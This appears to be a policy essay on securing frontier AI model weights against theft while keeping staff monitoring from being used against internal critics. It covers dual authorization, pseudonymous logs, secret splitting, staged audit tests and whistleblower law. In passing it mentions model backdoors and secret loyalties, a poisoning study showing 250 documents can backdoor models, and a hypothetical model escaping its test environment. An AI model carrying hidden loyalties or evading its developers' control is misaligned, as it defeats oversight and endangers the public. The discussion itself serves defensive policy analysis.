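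Security rules probably limit critics more by restricting what they know and can prove than by detecting their conversations. An employee who has never had access to the relevant compartment has no first-hand knowledge to share. Another may know that something is wrong but have no document to prove it, and a journalist would then need a second source before publishing. A secret loyalty in a model would be even harder to expose, because a convincing account would probably require training data or test results that nobody could recite from memory.

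A regulator with the power to demand documents needs much less from a critic. It may be enough for the critic to remember that a certain test took place in March and who ran it, because the regulator can then request the results if the company has kept them. Being able to speak from memory is therefore a much better answer to the worry about dissent where such a regulator exists and has staff who can understand the documents.

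### When security restrains the leaders

Some of the same controls make it harder for leaders to abuse a model. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) address secret changes to AI systems, including backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular phrase or situation triggers) and secret loyalties. They count both insiders and foreign states among the main threats, and call for strict access controls and tamper-proof logs. They think current models cannot yet scheme for an attacker across many different situations, but may be able to soon.

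Suppose a chief executive wants a private copy of the company's best model. At SL3, RAND would let no more than 20 people make copies of the weights. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, would have to approve each full copy. The chief executive could instead try to change the code that guards the weights, but at least two people would have to approve the change. At SL4, the change would also be delayed, for example by 24 hours, so that others can see it and block it.

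The chief executive might want to use the model without anyone watching, which might not require a copy. For sufficiently capable models, RAND also rules out any separate interface that avoids the usual limits and monitoring.

How well dual authorization works depends on who chooses the two people. As an illustration, suppose that 4 of the 20 people who can copy the weights would approve anything the chief executive wanted. If the chief executive can choose the approvers, the rule is useless. If software picks two of the 20 at random, the chance that both are allies is

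(4/20) × (3/19) ≈ 0.03, or about 3 percent.

A chief executive who could keep asking for new pairs would have about an even chance of success after 22 attempts. But each failed attempt would involve at least one person who wasn't an ally and could report it. Replacing some of the 20 custodians would be safer. If allies gradually replaced eight of the others, the chance of success on the first attempt would be (12/20) × (11/19), or about 35 percent. Someone who can appoint and remove custodians can therefore slowly defeat the rule without anyone breaking it. An awkward custodian is also easier to remove if a rescreening has just turned up a reason to do so.

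The approvers may depend on the leaders even if nobody planned it. Employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of its daily security decisions, according to Enikos' *OpenAI*, a Greek account of New York Times reporting from 2026. They said Sam Altman was not closely involved. There is nothing sinister about senior people deciding on security, but a rule that requires two approvals gives less protection when both come from executives who have worked closely together than when the approvers are independent.

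A log can fail in a similar way. A common way to make a log hard to alter is to give each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. Anyone who changes an old entry then has to recalculate every later code. An engineer with limited access can't do this unnoticed, but someone who controls the whole system might be able to. If someone outside that person's control already has a copy of the latest code, the mismatch can reveal the change. RAND adds hardware protection for logs at SL4, which makes changes harder still, but no technical protection helps if the only people who read the log work for the person it incriminates.

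These controls also leave a gap in training. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data a primary route to a compromised model. They cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Someone who can add documents to the training data could therefore compromise a model without touching the weights. Dual authorization would have to cover the data and the training code too, and the approvers would have to inspect what they approve, because two people can honestly approve a dataset of billions of documents without noticing 250 bad ones.

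The records that restrain a company's leaders are mostly about weights, code and data. They show who copied a model, who changed a program and where a set of documents came from. Monitoring employees' messages, debts and travel adds much less protection, because a leader who needs an accomplice can speak to that person in private. A company could therefore get most of the protection against its leaders without most of the monitoring that threatens critics.

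### Theft against abuse

Weak security would do little to protect critics inside the company, and it would make the model easier for outsiders to steal. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a rival state could erase years of technological advantage by stealing weights, and that thieves could remove the safeguards and distribute the modified model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) adds that whoever took an internal model could use it for their own AI research. An authoritarian government might also use a stolen model against its own dissidents, who are likely to be in more danger than dissenting employees at an AI company.

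Still, the total harm from theft is the wrong thing to weigh against the harm from abuse. What matters is how much a particular control changes the chance of each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reading employees' messages reduces the chance of a serious theft from 10 percent to 8 percent. It also makes exposure less likely, and so raises the chance of a successful abuse by leaders from 1 percent to 1.2 percent. The monitoring would be worthwhile unless the abuse was at least ten times as harmful as the theft, since

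2 percentage points ÷ 0.2 percentage points = 10.

Now suppose the company first limits bandwidth and restricts access, which lowers the chance of theft to 2 percent. Reading messages reduces it by the same proportion, to 1.6 percent, and still adds 0.2 points to the chance of abuse. The monitoring would do more harm than good if the abuse were only slightly more than twice as harmful as the theft. A leader who used AI to seize power in a large country could plausibly do that much damage.

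Nobody has reliable estimates of any of these numbers. The example only shows that monitoring messages becomes less valuable, and so harder to justify, as other defences improve. Dual authorization is much easier to assess, because a rule that leaders can't get around reduces both risks.

### Whether companies will build these defences

All of this could have little practical effect if companies never get near SL5. In June 2024, Gladstone AI, which investigated leading laboratories in coordination with the State Department, told The Washington Times (2024) that it had found minimal security. It said people had experimented with models on laptops without proper supervision, and its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, described staff taking their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work. Gladstone did not name the companies, and Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously.

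OpenAI still seems to have had serious weaknesses well after that, judging by the staff warnings and shared code repository that Reuters described in a November 2026 investigation, which NDTV carried in full. The repository's density may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. Three people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools without a security test.

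In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. From there they reached some internal systems, including the code repository. Thiergart and colleagues are designing defences against much larger operations, comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

In late October a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked Anthropic and gained access to Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic user account records.

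Competition is the obvious explanation for slow progress on security. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Reuters reports that extra security could also complicate OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to go public.

OpenAI disputes that it neglects the problem. It points to its security spending and recent actions, and says it now reviews its internal tools regularly and does not store weights in the main repository. One of Reuters' sources confirmed that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive work.

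One sign of real change is that OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers in August. In early November it announced another internal "security sprint", with help from Cathedral Systems, and raised its maximum reward for reporting flaws to $172,000, according to a post reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*.

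The SL5 Task Force aims for companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. Two or three years is little time for a company that only recently began regular reviews of its own tools. But the target is only to have the option, and a company could prepare buildings and chips without ever switching to the full regime. Governments could also push companies to strengthen their security. RAND has outlined several ways to do this, including enforced standards for high-risk developers and an authorization programme for companies that sell AI to federal agencies.

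A company is more likely to build part of the programme than all of it or none. New chips and shielded buildings take years, while software that searches messages can be running in weeks, costs little and doesn't slow down research. OpenAI was advertising for an insider-risk investigator in January 2024 and reportedly had its leak-search tool by February 2026, while its employees could still read about sensitive projects unrelated to their work. A company that continued in this way would have much of the monitoring that could expose a critic before it had the controls that restrain its leaders. Its weights would also remain fairly easy for a foreign state to steal.

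### When the added power is large

A programme to protect only the weights would add little to the power of a company that already reads its employees' messages and can dismiss them at will. A few custodians would face intrusive vetting, and most other staff new limits on what they could copy. If a regulator could demand the company's records, critics might even be safer, because the logs would contain evidence of what leaders had done.

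The added power would be much larger if the company also decided to keep its research ideas secret from states, and so extended vetting and message monitoring to most researchers. It would be larger still if the chief executive chose the approvers and could cite security as a reason not to explain a decision. Where the law requires employers to justify monitoring, as in much of Europe, fear of espionage could give them a justification they previously lacked. An American employer would gain less, because it usually needs no such justification to read an employee's work email.

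## Design choices that separate catching thieves from catching critics

Any company that tries to protect its weights from a state will keep some records about its staff. How useful those records are against a critic depends on what they contain, who can open them and how long the company keeps them. Nine design choices affect this, from whether to make a record at all to who employs the people who read it. They come partly from published security research and partly from inference, and no published standard seems to include them all.

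### Preventing theft without recording people

A company has less need to know what each employee was doing if its controls stop the weights from leaving. One such control is the limit on outbound bandwidth. Another is confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the processor, so an administrator who controls the rest of the machine still can't read the weights. Prevention is the choice that depends least on anyone's good behaviour, because leaders can't search records that the company never made.

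Prevention is also expensive. In *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth, but neither was among their six most cost-effective areas. And prevention can't stop someone whose job includes moving the weights, so the company will still want some records.

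A company might install the new hardware and keep all its old monitoring, so the designer could name the monitoring that each new control replaces. For example, a server with no working USB ports doesn't need alerts about USB drives. It also helps to choose controls that treat everyone alike. A block on large transfers depends only on what someone sends, while a rule that lets managers remove people from a project gives leaders a way to isolate a critic.

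### Keeping messages out of the log

A log of access to weights and encryption keys needs to show the account, the file or key, what the account did, how much data moved, when, and who approved it. It doesn't need to include anything the employee wrote. The auditing section of NIST's catalogue of security controls includes a control for limiting the personal information in log entries to elements identified in a privacy assessment. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues has no section on auditing, so for now a company following it has to decide for itself what to log.

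Email and chat systems will store messages anyway, so the rule has to cover both the log and access to those systems. If the security team's software has no standing connection to them, nobody can feed it a news article and get back a list of employees who wrote something similar. This restriction mostly weakens the protection of research ideas, which someone can send out in an ordinary message. A company worried about this could let investigators read one account's messages after other evidence points to that account and several people have approved.

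Logs meant to exclude content tend to capture some of it anyway. A filename such as "draft letter to regulator" reveals its author's plans even if the log omits the text. Prompts that employees write to AI agents do the same, but investigators need them after an incident. The designer can log files by number and keep prompts in a separate encrypted store. Logged email addresses also expose employees, since a record of a single email to a regulator identifies the sender whatever the email says.

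Companies also find new uses for records after collecting them. *A Secure and Privacy-Friendly Logging Scheme* (2024) warns that permanent monitoring can become a way to assess productivity, and describes a company that recorded its employees' holiday experiences, symptoms and diagnoses.

### Pseudonyms until an alert passes a threshold

Analysts who watch a log don't usually need to know whose account they see. Software can replace each name with a code, such as "user 4471", and encrypt the list that matches codes to names. Because each person keeps the same code, analysts can still see that one account has repeatedly tried to open the weights. They ask for the name only when the attempts pass a threshold the company set in advance, such as three unapproved attempts in a week.

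Researchers have worked on pseudonymous auditing since at least 1997, when Sobirey, Fischer-Hübner and Rannenberg published a paper on it (cited in *FLAIM*, a framework for anonymizing logs). *Sharing Computer Network Logs for Security and Privacy* (Slagell and Yurcik, 2004) describes a later attempt by Biskup and Flegel to make software recover the name behind a pseudonym automatically after a certain number of events. The software then has to predict when somebody will need the name, which is almost as hard as detecting the intruder.

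If activity logs use pseudonyms, an analyst can't look up a colleague out of curiosity. A leader who wants to know what a particular critic did last month has to ask someone to unlock the list that matches pseudonyms to names.

Anonymizing logs may weaken some detection. *Evaluating the Utility of Anonymized Network Traces for Intrusion Detection* (2007) points out that anonymization removes information and can introduce false patterns. It proposes measuring the damage by running the same detector on the original and anonymized logs and comparing the alerts, treating the original ones as correct. A company could test a month of its own logs this way before adopting anonymization. Consistent codes should do much less damage than logging whole teams instead of individuals. The 2024 logging paper notes that team-level logs don't let a company identify a saboteur, who may not even belong to the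 team.

Pseudonyms fail when someone knows enough about the person behind the code. *PEEPLL* (2019), which proposes a framework for pseudonymizing events, concludes that pseudonyms can't provide full privacy. As an illustration, suppose a leader knows that a critic works in one of 20 equal teams, was on leave in a week when a twentieth of the staff were away, and is among the tenth who start before seven. In a company of 5,000, the number of people who fit is about

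5,000 × 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/10 ≈ 1.

The company could change everyone's code each month to limit how much anyone could learn from one code. But a thief who worked slowly would then look like several people. Software could keep a running total of the data each account has moved, even as its code changes, without showing analysts which codes belong to the same account.

An executive might order an administrator to open the raw logs, so the software has to replace names with codes when it first writes an entry. Door records and personnel files need the same treatment. Much of the research on anonymizing logs addresses a different danger. Slagell and Yurcik, for example, assume that a network's administrators can see the raw logs, and try to protect the logs from outsiders who receive a copy.

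### Splitting the power to reveal a name

If one security officer can unlock the list of names, a leader has to persuade only one person. Cryptography can divide that power. In 1979 Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a secret among several holders so that any chosen number of them can recover it. To require three of five, a computer draws a random parabola whose height at zero is the secret, and gives each holder one other point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola. Two points fit a parabola for every possible value of the secret, so two holders together learn nothing about it. (Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, which makes this guarantee exact.)

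Once three holders have reassembled a key, anyone who copies it can decrypt every name it protects. The company can avoid this by using a separate key for each name, or threshold decryption, where each holder's computer does part of the decryption and the whole key never exists in one place.

The next question is how often leaders would get their way. As an illustration, suppose that a chief executive makes an improper request and that each of five holders independently gives in with probability 0.3. If the rule requires three holders, the request succeeds when three, four or five give in:

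(10 × 0.3³ × 0.7²) + (5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7) + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.132 + 0.028 + 0.002 ≈ 0.16.

Now suppose two of the five always obey the chief executive. Only one of the other three has to give in, so the chance is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66.

If the rule requires four holders, two of the other three have to give in, and the chance falls to

(3 × 0.3² × 0.7) + 0.3³ ≈ 0.22.

A stricter rule also slows down real investigations. Suppose each holder takes four hours on average to answer, and that someone who hasn't answered yet is no more likely to do so in the next hour than in any other. The first of five answers then arrives after 4/5 of an hour on average, the second 4/4 of an hour later, and so on. The average wait for three approvals is

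4/5 + 4/4 + 4/3 ≈ 3.1 hours,

and a fourth adds 4/2, or two hours. This assumes that everyone who answers says yes. If each holder in fact approves a justified request 95 percent of the time, some requests will also fail.

| Holders who must agree | Improper request succeeds, no allies | Improper request succeeds, two allies | Justified request fails | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 66% | 0.1% | 3.1 hours |
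| 4 of 5 | 3% | 22% | 2% | 5.1 hours |

A two-hour delay hardly matters if the bandwidth limit means that stealing the weights would take months. It could matter if an intruder is destroying data, and NIST warns about the risk of requiring two approvals where safety depends on an immediate response. But the most urgent step is to freeze the account, and software can do that to user 4471 immediately, without a name, while the key holders decide whether to identify the user. The freeze should end after a day unless the key holders extend it, because otherwise it would become another way to cut off a critic.

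The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that the holders decide independently. If the chief executive tells all five the same lie, they may all believe it. A lie that has a 30 percent chance of convincing all of them, and otherwise convinces none, is equally likely to succeed whether the rule requires three holders or five. The holders therefore need to see the coded log entries, not just the requester's summary. Five executives are also a poor choice of holders, and a better group might include a director, an outside lawyer and someone the staff elected.

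### A record of every search

Investigators need to search the logs, and each search should create an entry in a second log that they can't edit. The entry would list the investigator's name, the search terms, the case number, the reason for the search, who requested it and how many people the results covered. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends backup storage that makes log data unchangeable. NIST's audit controls include an option to require two people's approval before anyone moves or deletes log data.

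This makes it riskier for an investigator to do an executive a favour, because the investigator's name is on the search. It weakens security only slightly. The second log would be valuable to a spy, since it shows whom the company suspects, so few people should be able to read it.

It does nothing if nobody checks it. Suppose 25 investigators each make 20 searches a day for 250 days, which comes to 125,000 searches a year. An auditor who reads a random 1 percent will look at 1,250 of them. If three searches in the year were improper, the chance of finding at least one is

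1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.03.

A targeted check would work much better. The auditor could pull every search that has no case number and every search whose results include someone who recently raised a concern. To find the second kind, the auditor needs a list of the people who raised concerns, and the security team must never see that list.

An investigator could also copy a month of logs to another computer and search them there, so the second log has to record exports. Software that reads everything continuously is in effect running a permanent search, so the second log should also record the software's rules and who changes them. Otherwise a leader could lower an alert threshold until the software flagged the person they wanted to target.

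### Deleting records on a schedule

A leader can search old records for a violation only if the company has kept them. RAND's list recommends keeping security-camera footage and access logs for computing facilities for 90 days. If OpenAI had applied a similar limit to messages and shared documents in 2024, it might not have found the document Leopold Aschenbrenner had sent out more than six months earlier, or the private message from five or six months earlier.

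The same limit would help a patient thief. Linwei Ding copied files for about a year, and a company that discovered such a case six months after the last upload would find nothing in a 90-day log. The company can reduce this problem by keeping small summaries for longer, such as the total amount of data each coded account moved each month. These totals would reveal a slow theft years later without recording what anyone thought or wrote.

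Records that could expose abuses by leaders should be kept longest, because otherwise an executive could wait for the evidence to be deleted. Approvals to copy the weights, changes to training code and the log of investigators' searches might be worth keeping for ten years, while door records and prompts could be deleted after 90 days.

A company can keep records in storage that nobody can alter and still effectively delete them on schedule. It encrypts each month's records with a different key and destroys that key when the retention period ends, which makes the records unreadable.

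Deletion often misses copies. Investigators keep extracts in case files, and an AI tool may have its own index of old messages. A company may also have to suspend deletion when a court requires it to preserve evidence, and a leader who wanted to keep everything could declare a permanent investigation. An order to suspend deletion should therefore name the case and the accounts it covers, and expire unless someone outside management renews it.

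### Ruling out dissent as grounds for an alert

*Audit-LLM* (2024) proposes a system in which several language models examine logs together to find malicious insiders. In one of its worked examples, an employee logs in more often than average, visits websites about recording other people's keystrokes, downloads a suspicious program, and writes an email expressing dissatisfaction and claiming to be irreplaceable. The verdict is "malicious", and job dissatisfaction is one of the three stated reasons. The other evidence would support that verdict well even without the email.

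In another example, a user logs in four times, which is above average, and visits a WikiLeaks page. The verdict is again "malicious", and it rests on the visit. Without the visit, the system would have almost no evidence against this person. A rule against using dissent as evidence would therefore have prevented this weak accusation and still let the system detect the keystroke recorder.

Such a rule would cover complaints, criticism of the company, contact with regulators and journalists, and poor reviews that might be a reaction to any of these. Threats to damage systems could still count. The rule would probably weaken protection against theft only slightly, but it may weaken protection against sabotage more, because resentment is a more plausible motive for sabotage.

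Even if software is barred from using complaints, it may learn from past cases to react to what accompanies a dispute with managers, such as more meetings with human resources, reading company policies and perhaps working odd hours. An auditor can test for this by inventing pairs of employees who differ only in that one has complained and has had the meetings and done the reading that usually follow. Both should get the same score. Managers can also get around the ban by reporting a critic to the security team, so the team should accept only tips that describe an act, such as copying a file, rather than an attitude.

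### Executives and the security team's employer

Monitoring executives under the same rules as everyone else is fair and also good for security. Executives have wide access, and spies want what they know. OpenAI found the hidden recorder in a room that its executives used. If executives' accounts are exempt from alerts, an intruder with an executive's password can work without triggering any.

If executives aren't exempt from monitoring, the weight logs cover a leader who asks for a private copy, and the search log contains the executive's own requests. The main drawback is that the security team can see sensitive business, such as merger talks, but this problem is much smaller if the log leaves out messages. Exemptions tend to return in small ways, for example through an assistant's account or a second phone that the company doesn't manage.

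An alert about the chief executive is of little use if it goes to someone the chief executive can fire. The software could send alerts about senior leaders straight to a committee of the board. The head of security could also report to that committee, which would set the pay for the job and decide who is hired or fired. The chief executive could still ask the security team for help, but couldn't punish it for refusing.

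Directors meet only occasionally and often know little about computer security, so the head of security would need the power to act in an emergency without waiting for them. A head of security outside the management team may also hear about new projects late and find it harder to get funding for defences. Formal independence can also turn out to be weak. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he was back within days.

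### Could a spy hide behind these rules?

A security officer might object that all these protections also help spies. A spy would also get a coded name, the same deletion schedule and the same delay while key holders decide. A clever spy might file a complaint first, so that any later investigation looked like retaliation.

Under the rule on dissent, a complaint can't be used as evidence against the person who made it, but it doesn't give them immunity either. If user 4471 tries to copy an encryption key, the attempt itself triggers the alert, so the software doesn't need a record of whether that person has ever complained. The key holders see the same entries they would see for anybody else.

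The known cases suggest that investigators would still have most of the useful evidence under these rules. Ding uploaded hundreds of files to a personal account, which coded logs would also have shown. In Abdulrahman Alfozan's case, the security team found a physical device, and all nine choices allow sweeps and cameras in sensitive rooms. Investigators would have needed approval to look at the questions he had asked internal tools. The key holders would very likely have given it after the discovery of a hidden recorder, and a few hours' delay would have made little difference. The allegations remain unproven, and both men left more traces than a professional might.

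Alert thresholds and limits on combining records would help some spies. Someone who steals ideas by remembering them, travels a little more than usual and has unexplained money may never pass a threshold on any one record, whereas a team that could freely combine names, trips and messages might notice. For the handful of people who know an exceptionally dangerous or valuable secret, a company could reasonably lower the thresholds and collect more, provided those people know about it and several holders still have to approve any search of their messages. Doing the same to thousands of others is much harder to justify, since alerts triggered by complaints and outside contacts will probably flag more whistleblowers than spies.

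A spy could also become a key holder. One share reveals no names, but its holder would learn about investigations and could warn a colleague. Blocking a request takes three refusals under the three-of-five rule and only two under the four-of-five rule. The stricter rule therefore protects critics better but is easier for a foreign service to obstruct. A company that worries more about infiltration than about abuse by its own chief executive might sensibly choose the three-of-five rule. It should vet the holders as carefully as the people who handle the weights.

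### Testing the rules with a fictional informant

Written rules are poor evidence of how a security team would respond if the chief executive asked it to investigate an internal critic. An outside auditor could test this by staging such a request.

The auditor stages a disclosure. A volunteer on the staff opens a few marked documents and emails an address that appears to belong to a regulator. An executive who knows about the test then phones an investigator and asks who has been talking to the regulator, giving a plausible reason, such as a possible foreign leak. Nobody on the security team knows that the request is a test. If the team identifies anyone, it will be the volunteer, so no real informant is harmed.

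A team could pass this test by refusing every request, so the auditor also stages a theft. A test account tries to copy a dummy file of weights. The same executive asks who is behind it, and the security team should find out quickly.

| What the auditor checks | The rules are working | The rules have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Who refuses | The investigator or the key holders turn down the request about the regulator | Somebody supplies a name or a short list as a favour |
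| What the log contains | The request, the reason given and any search, even though the executive only phoned | Nothing, or an entry that somebody added after the auditor asked |
| Who hears about it | The security team or its software informs the board committee | The committee learns of the request from the auditor |
| The staged theft | The key holders approve and the team has a name within hours | The team stalls, or treats both requests the same way |

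One refusal doesn't prove much. If investigators would give in 30 percent of the time, a single test has a 70 percent chance of missing the problem. Nine tests in a row without a failure would happen only

0.7⁹ ≈ 4 percent

of the time, so the auditor would have to repeat the exercise over a year or two, with different executives and excuses. Staff will learn that such tests exist. That is mostly an advantage, because an investigator who suspects a trap has a good excuse to refuse a real request. An executive caught making a real one might claim that it was a test, so the auditor should deposit a sealed description of each test with the board committee beforehand.

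### Whether the auditors promised in September 2026 could run it

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and committed the company to admitting outside evaluators. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could check whether the company follows its safety practices and report incidents. That month, Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

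On September 29 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers as controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them. The external auditor is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). These controls concern what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and the four layers include nothing about how a company monitors its staff. The accord is voluntary, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that without uniform rules, evaluators have less power than the companies they assess.

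Anthropic has gone furthest in carrying out its promise. In October it gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and the company's practices, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. METR might therefore be able to ask how Anthropic investigates leaks. But it can't see legally privileged information, which could include an investigation run by the company's lawyers. METR would also need Anthropic's separate agreement to deceive the security team with a staged request.

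OpenAI's terms are narrower. On November 16 it signed agreements with four organizations, thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, although it had also asked to analyse internal incidents. Apollo Research will study whether models could work covertly against their developers, Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models. None of them has access to Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. According to thezvi, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

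The publication rule would be a particular problem for this test. Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined. If an investigator agreed by phone to find an informant, an auditor who wanted to report this would have little evidence beyond that conversation, unless the search log also recorded it.

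Staff would have to feel safe talking to the auditor too. Tomek Korbak, who says he lost his job over how he communicated with METR, wants companies to write clear rules for such contact, according to Hindustan Times. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Meanwhile, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that companies and evaluators were discussing whether, to prevent leaks, company employees should observe embedded evaluators as they worked. An interview would not be private if one of those observers were in the room.

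Under the terms made public so far, none of the promised auditors clearly has the authority to run the test. The board committee that the accord calls for could give one of them that authority. The committee would have to order the security team to cooperate, open the search log, permit the deception and let the auditor publish the result.

The choice of auditor would also matter. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic pays for that work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. An auditor has even more reason to avoid such business if it might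 have to report that the chief executive's staff hunt for informants.

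## Access agreements and the freedom to report

Auditors and regulators will learn little from employees who believe they have signed away the right to talk. Control PS-6 of the SL5 Standard requires staff to sign access agreements before they can use the company's systems and information. NIST's text for the control lists nondisclosure agreements, acceptable-use rules and conflict-of-interest agreements as examples.

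### What staff sign at each level

Thiergart and colleagues make the agreements stricter as a job's sensitivity level rises. The right-hand column of this table is an inference.

| Level | What the agreement adds | How it could deter or expose someone who reports abuse |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Nondisclosure agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring | Fear of a lawsuit; fear that the company will see a draft complaint |
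| SenL-3 | Reports of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs | The employee may have to name a foreign official or reporter; advising a watchdog group could count as a second job |
| SenL-4 | Notice of travel; acknowledgement of dual authorization | A trip to meet a regulator or lawyer appears in the company's records |
| SenL-5 | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving | People who know the most stay bound after they no longer fear dismissal |

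Staff sign the agreement again when their level changes, after each rescreening, when the company updates it, or annually. Anyone who refuses loses access. A company could therefore add a restriction during a dispute, and a critic would have to accept it or stop working.

A nondisclosure agreement can silence people even if no court would enforce it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites a March report by the Government Accountability Office, which found that employees often don't know such agreements are unenforceable. The acknowledgement of monitoring may frighten people, but it also warns them not to write to a regulator from a work laptop.

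The duties at SenL-3 and SenL-4 resemble those of government staff. A directive from the Security Executive Agent (2017), the official who sets vetting rules across the US government, requires people with access to classified information to report foreign travel and close or continuing foreign ties. Casual public contact with foreigners is exempt, so a chat at a conference would not normally count. But they must report contact with any journalist who seeks classified information, even if they reveal nothing. A company that copied this rule would learn which of its employees reporters had approached.

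Restrictions after employment matter because former employees can otherwise speak most freely. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The SL5 draft doesn't specify whether its post-employment restrictions would cover criticism. They may concern only secrets and future jobs.

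The draft's sections on personnel and insider threats don't cover protected disclosures. They leave the full terms for each level to the separate SenL Framework, which could contain an exception for such disclosures. A company should decide whether its access agreements will include that exception before anyone signs one.

### Rules that ask for security and protect reporting

California and the European Union both ask developers to guard their models and leave employees free to report certain dangers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law in September 2025. The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to the most capable general-purpose AI models. Companies may follow the code or show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act, as ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of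 Practice* (2025) explains.

| | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" | Companies commit to "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for models and physical infrastructure |
| Retaliation | Developers may not have a "rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that prevents a protected disclosure, or retaliate for one | "Not retaliating in any form" against workers who inform the authorities about systemic risks |
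| Who may receive a report | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or investigators inside the company | Competent authorities |

SB 53 is firmer on retaliation than the EU code but less firm on security. It requires a company to describe its security practices but lets the company choose them. The EU code sets a security standard, though a vague one, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that it covers insider risks. But the code lists non-retaliation only as an example of a healthy risk culture. Employees in Europe can rely more on the EU's whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to reports of violations of the act.

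A developer can plan for both sets of rules together. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), written for a hypothetical company, draws on both.

SB 53 would still leave many potential witnesses to an abuse of power unprotected. Its new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains a weight enclave might not qualify, and lawmakers removed coverage for contractors before the bill passed.

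The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk involves a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and that takes one of several listed forms. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, these include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". A model with a secret loyalty to the chief executive would not clearly fit, because it would be obeying the developer's own leader. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity, which would matter if officials took part in the abuse.

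An employee might be better off relying on older California law. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, California already protects workers who report a violation of any law to the government or inside their company. A report that a leader committed fraud to hide the loyalty would probably qualify, though a report of dangerous but legal conduct would not.

SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must share these reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, but not with an officer or director whom the report accuses. The anonymity is weak if an employee opens the reporting form on a monitored laptop and the security team can look up who did so. To prevent this, the company would have to keep visits to the form out of its logs or let people use it from their own devices at home.

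### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect staff at AI companies who report a "substantial and specific" threat to national security or to the public's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Their version also covers contractors. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act contains protections too. All three were still proposals on August 20, 2026, when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch published their article.

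A case in the article illustrates the difference from existing law. Suppose an OpenAI employee had realised beforehand that a model might break out of its test environment and reach Hugging Face, and had warned a government agency. It is unclear whether current law would have protected the employee, because the warning would have been about a danger and perhaps not a crime.

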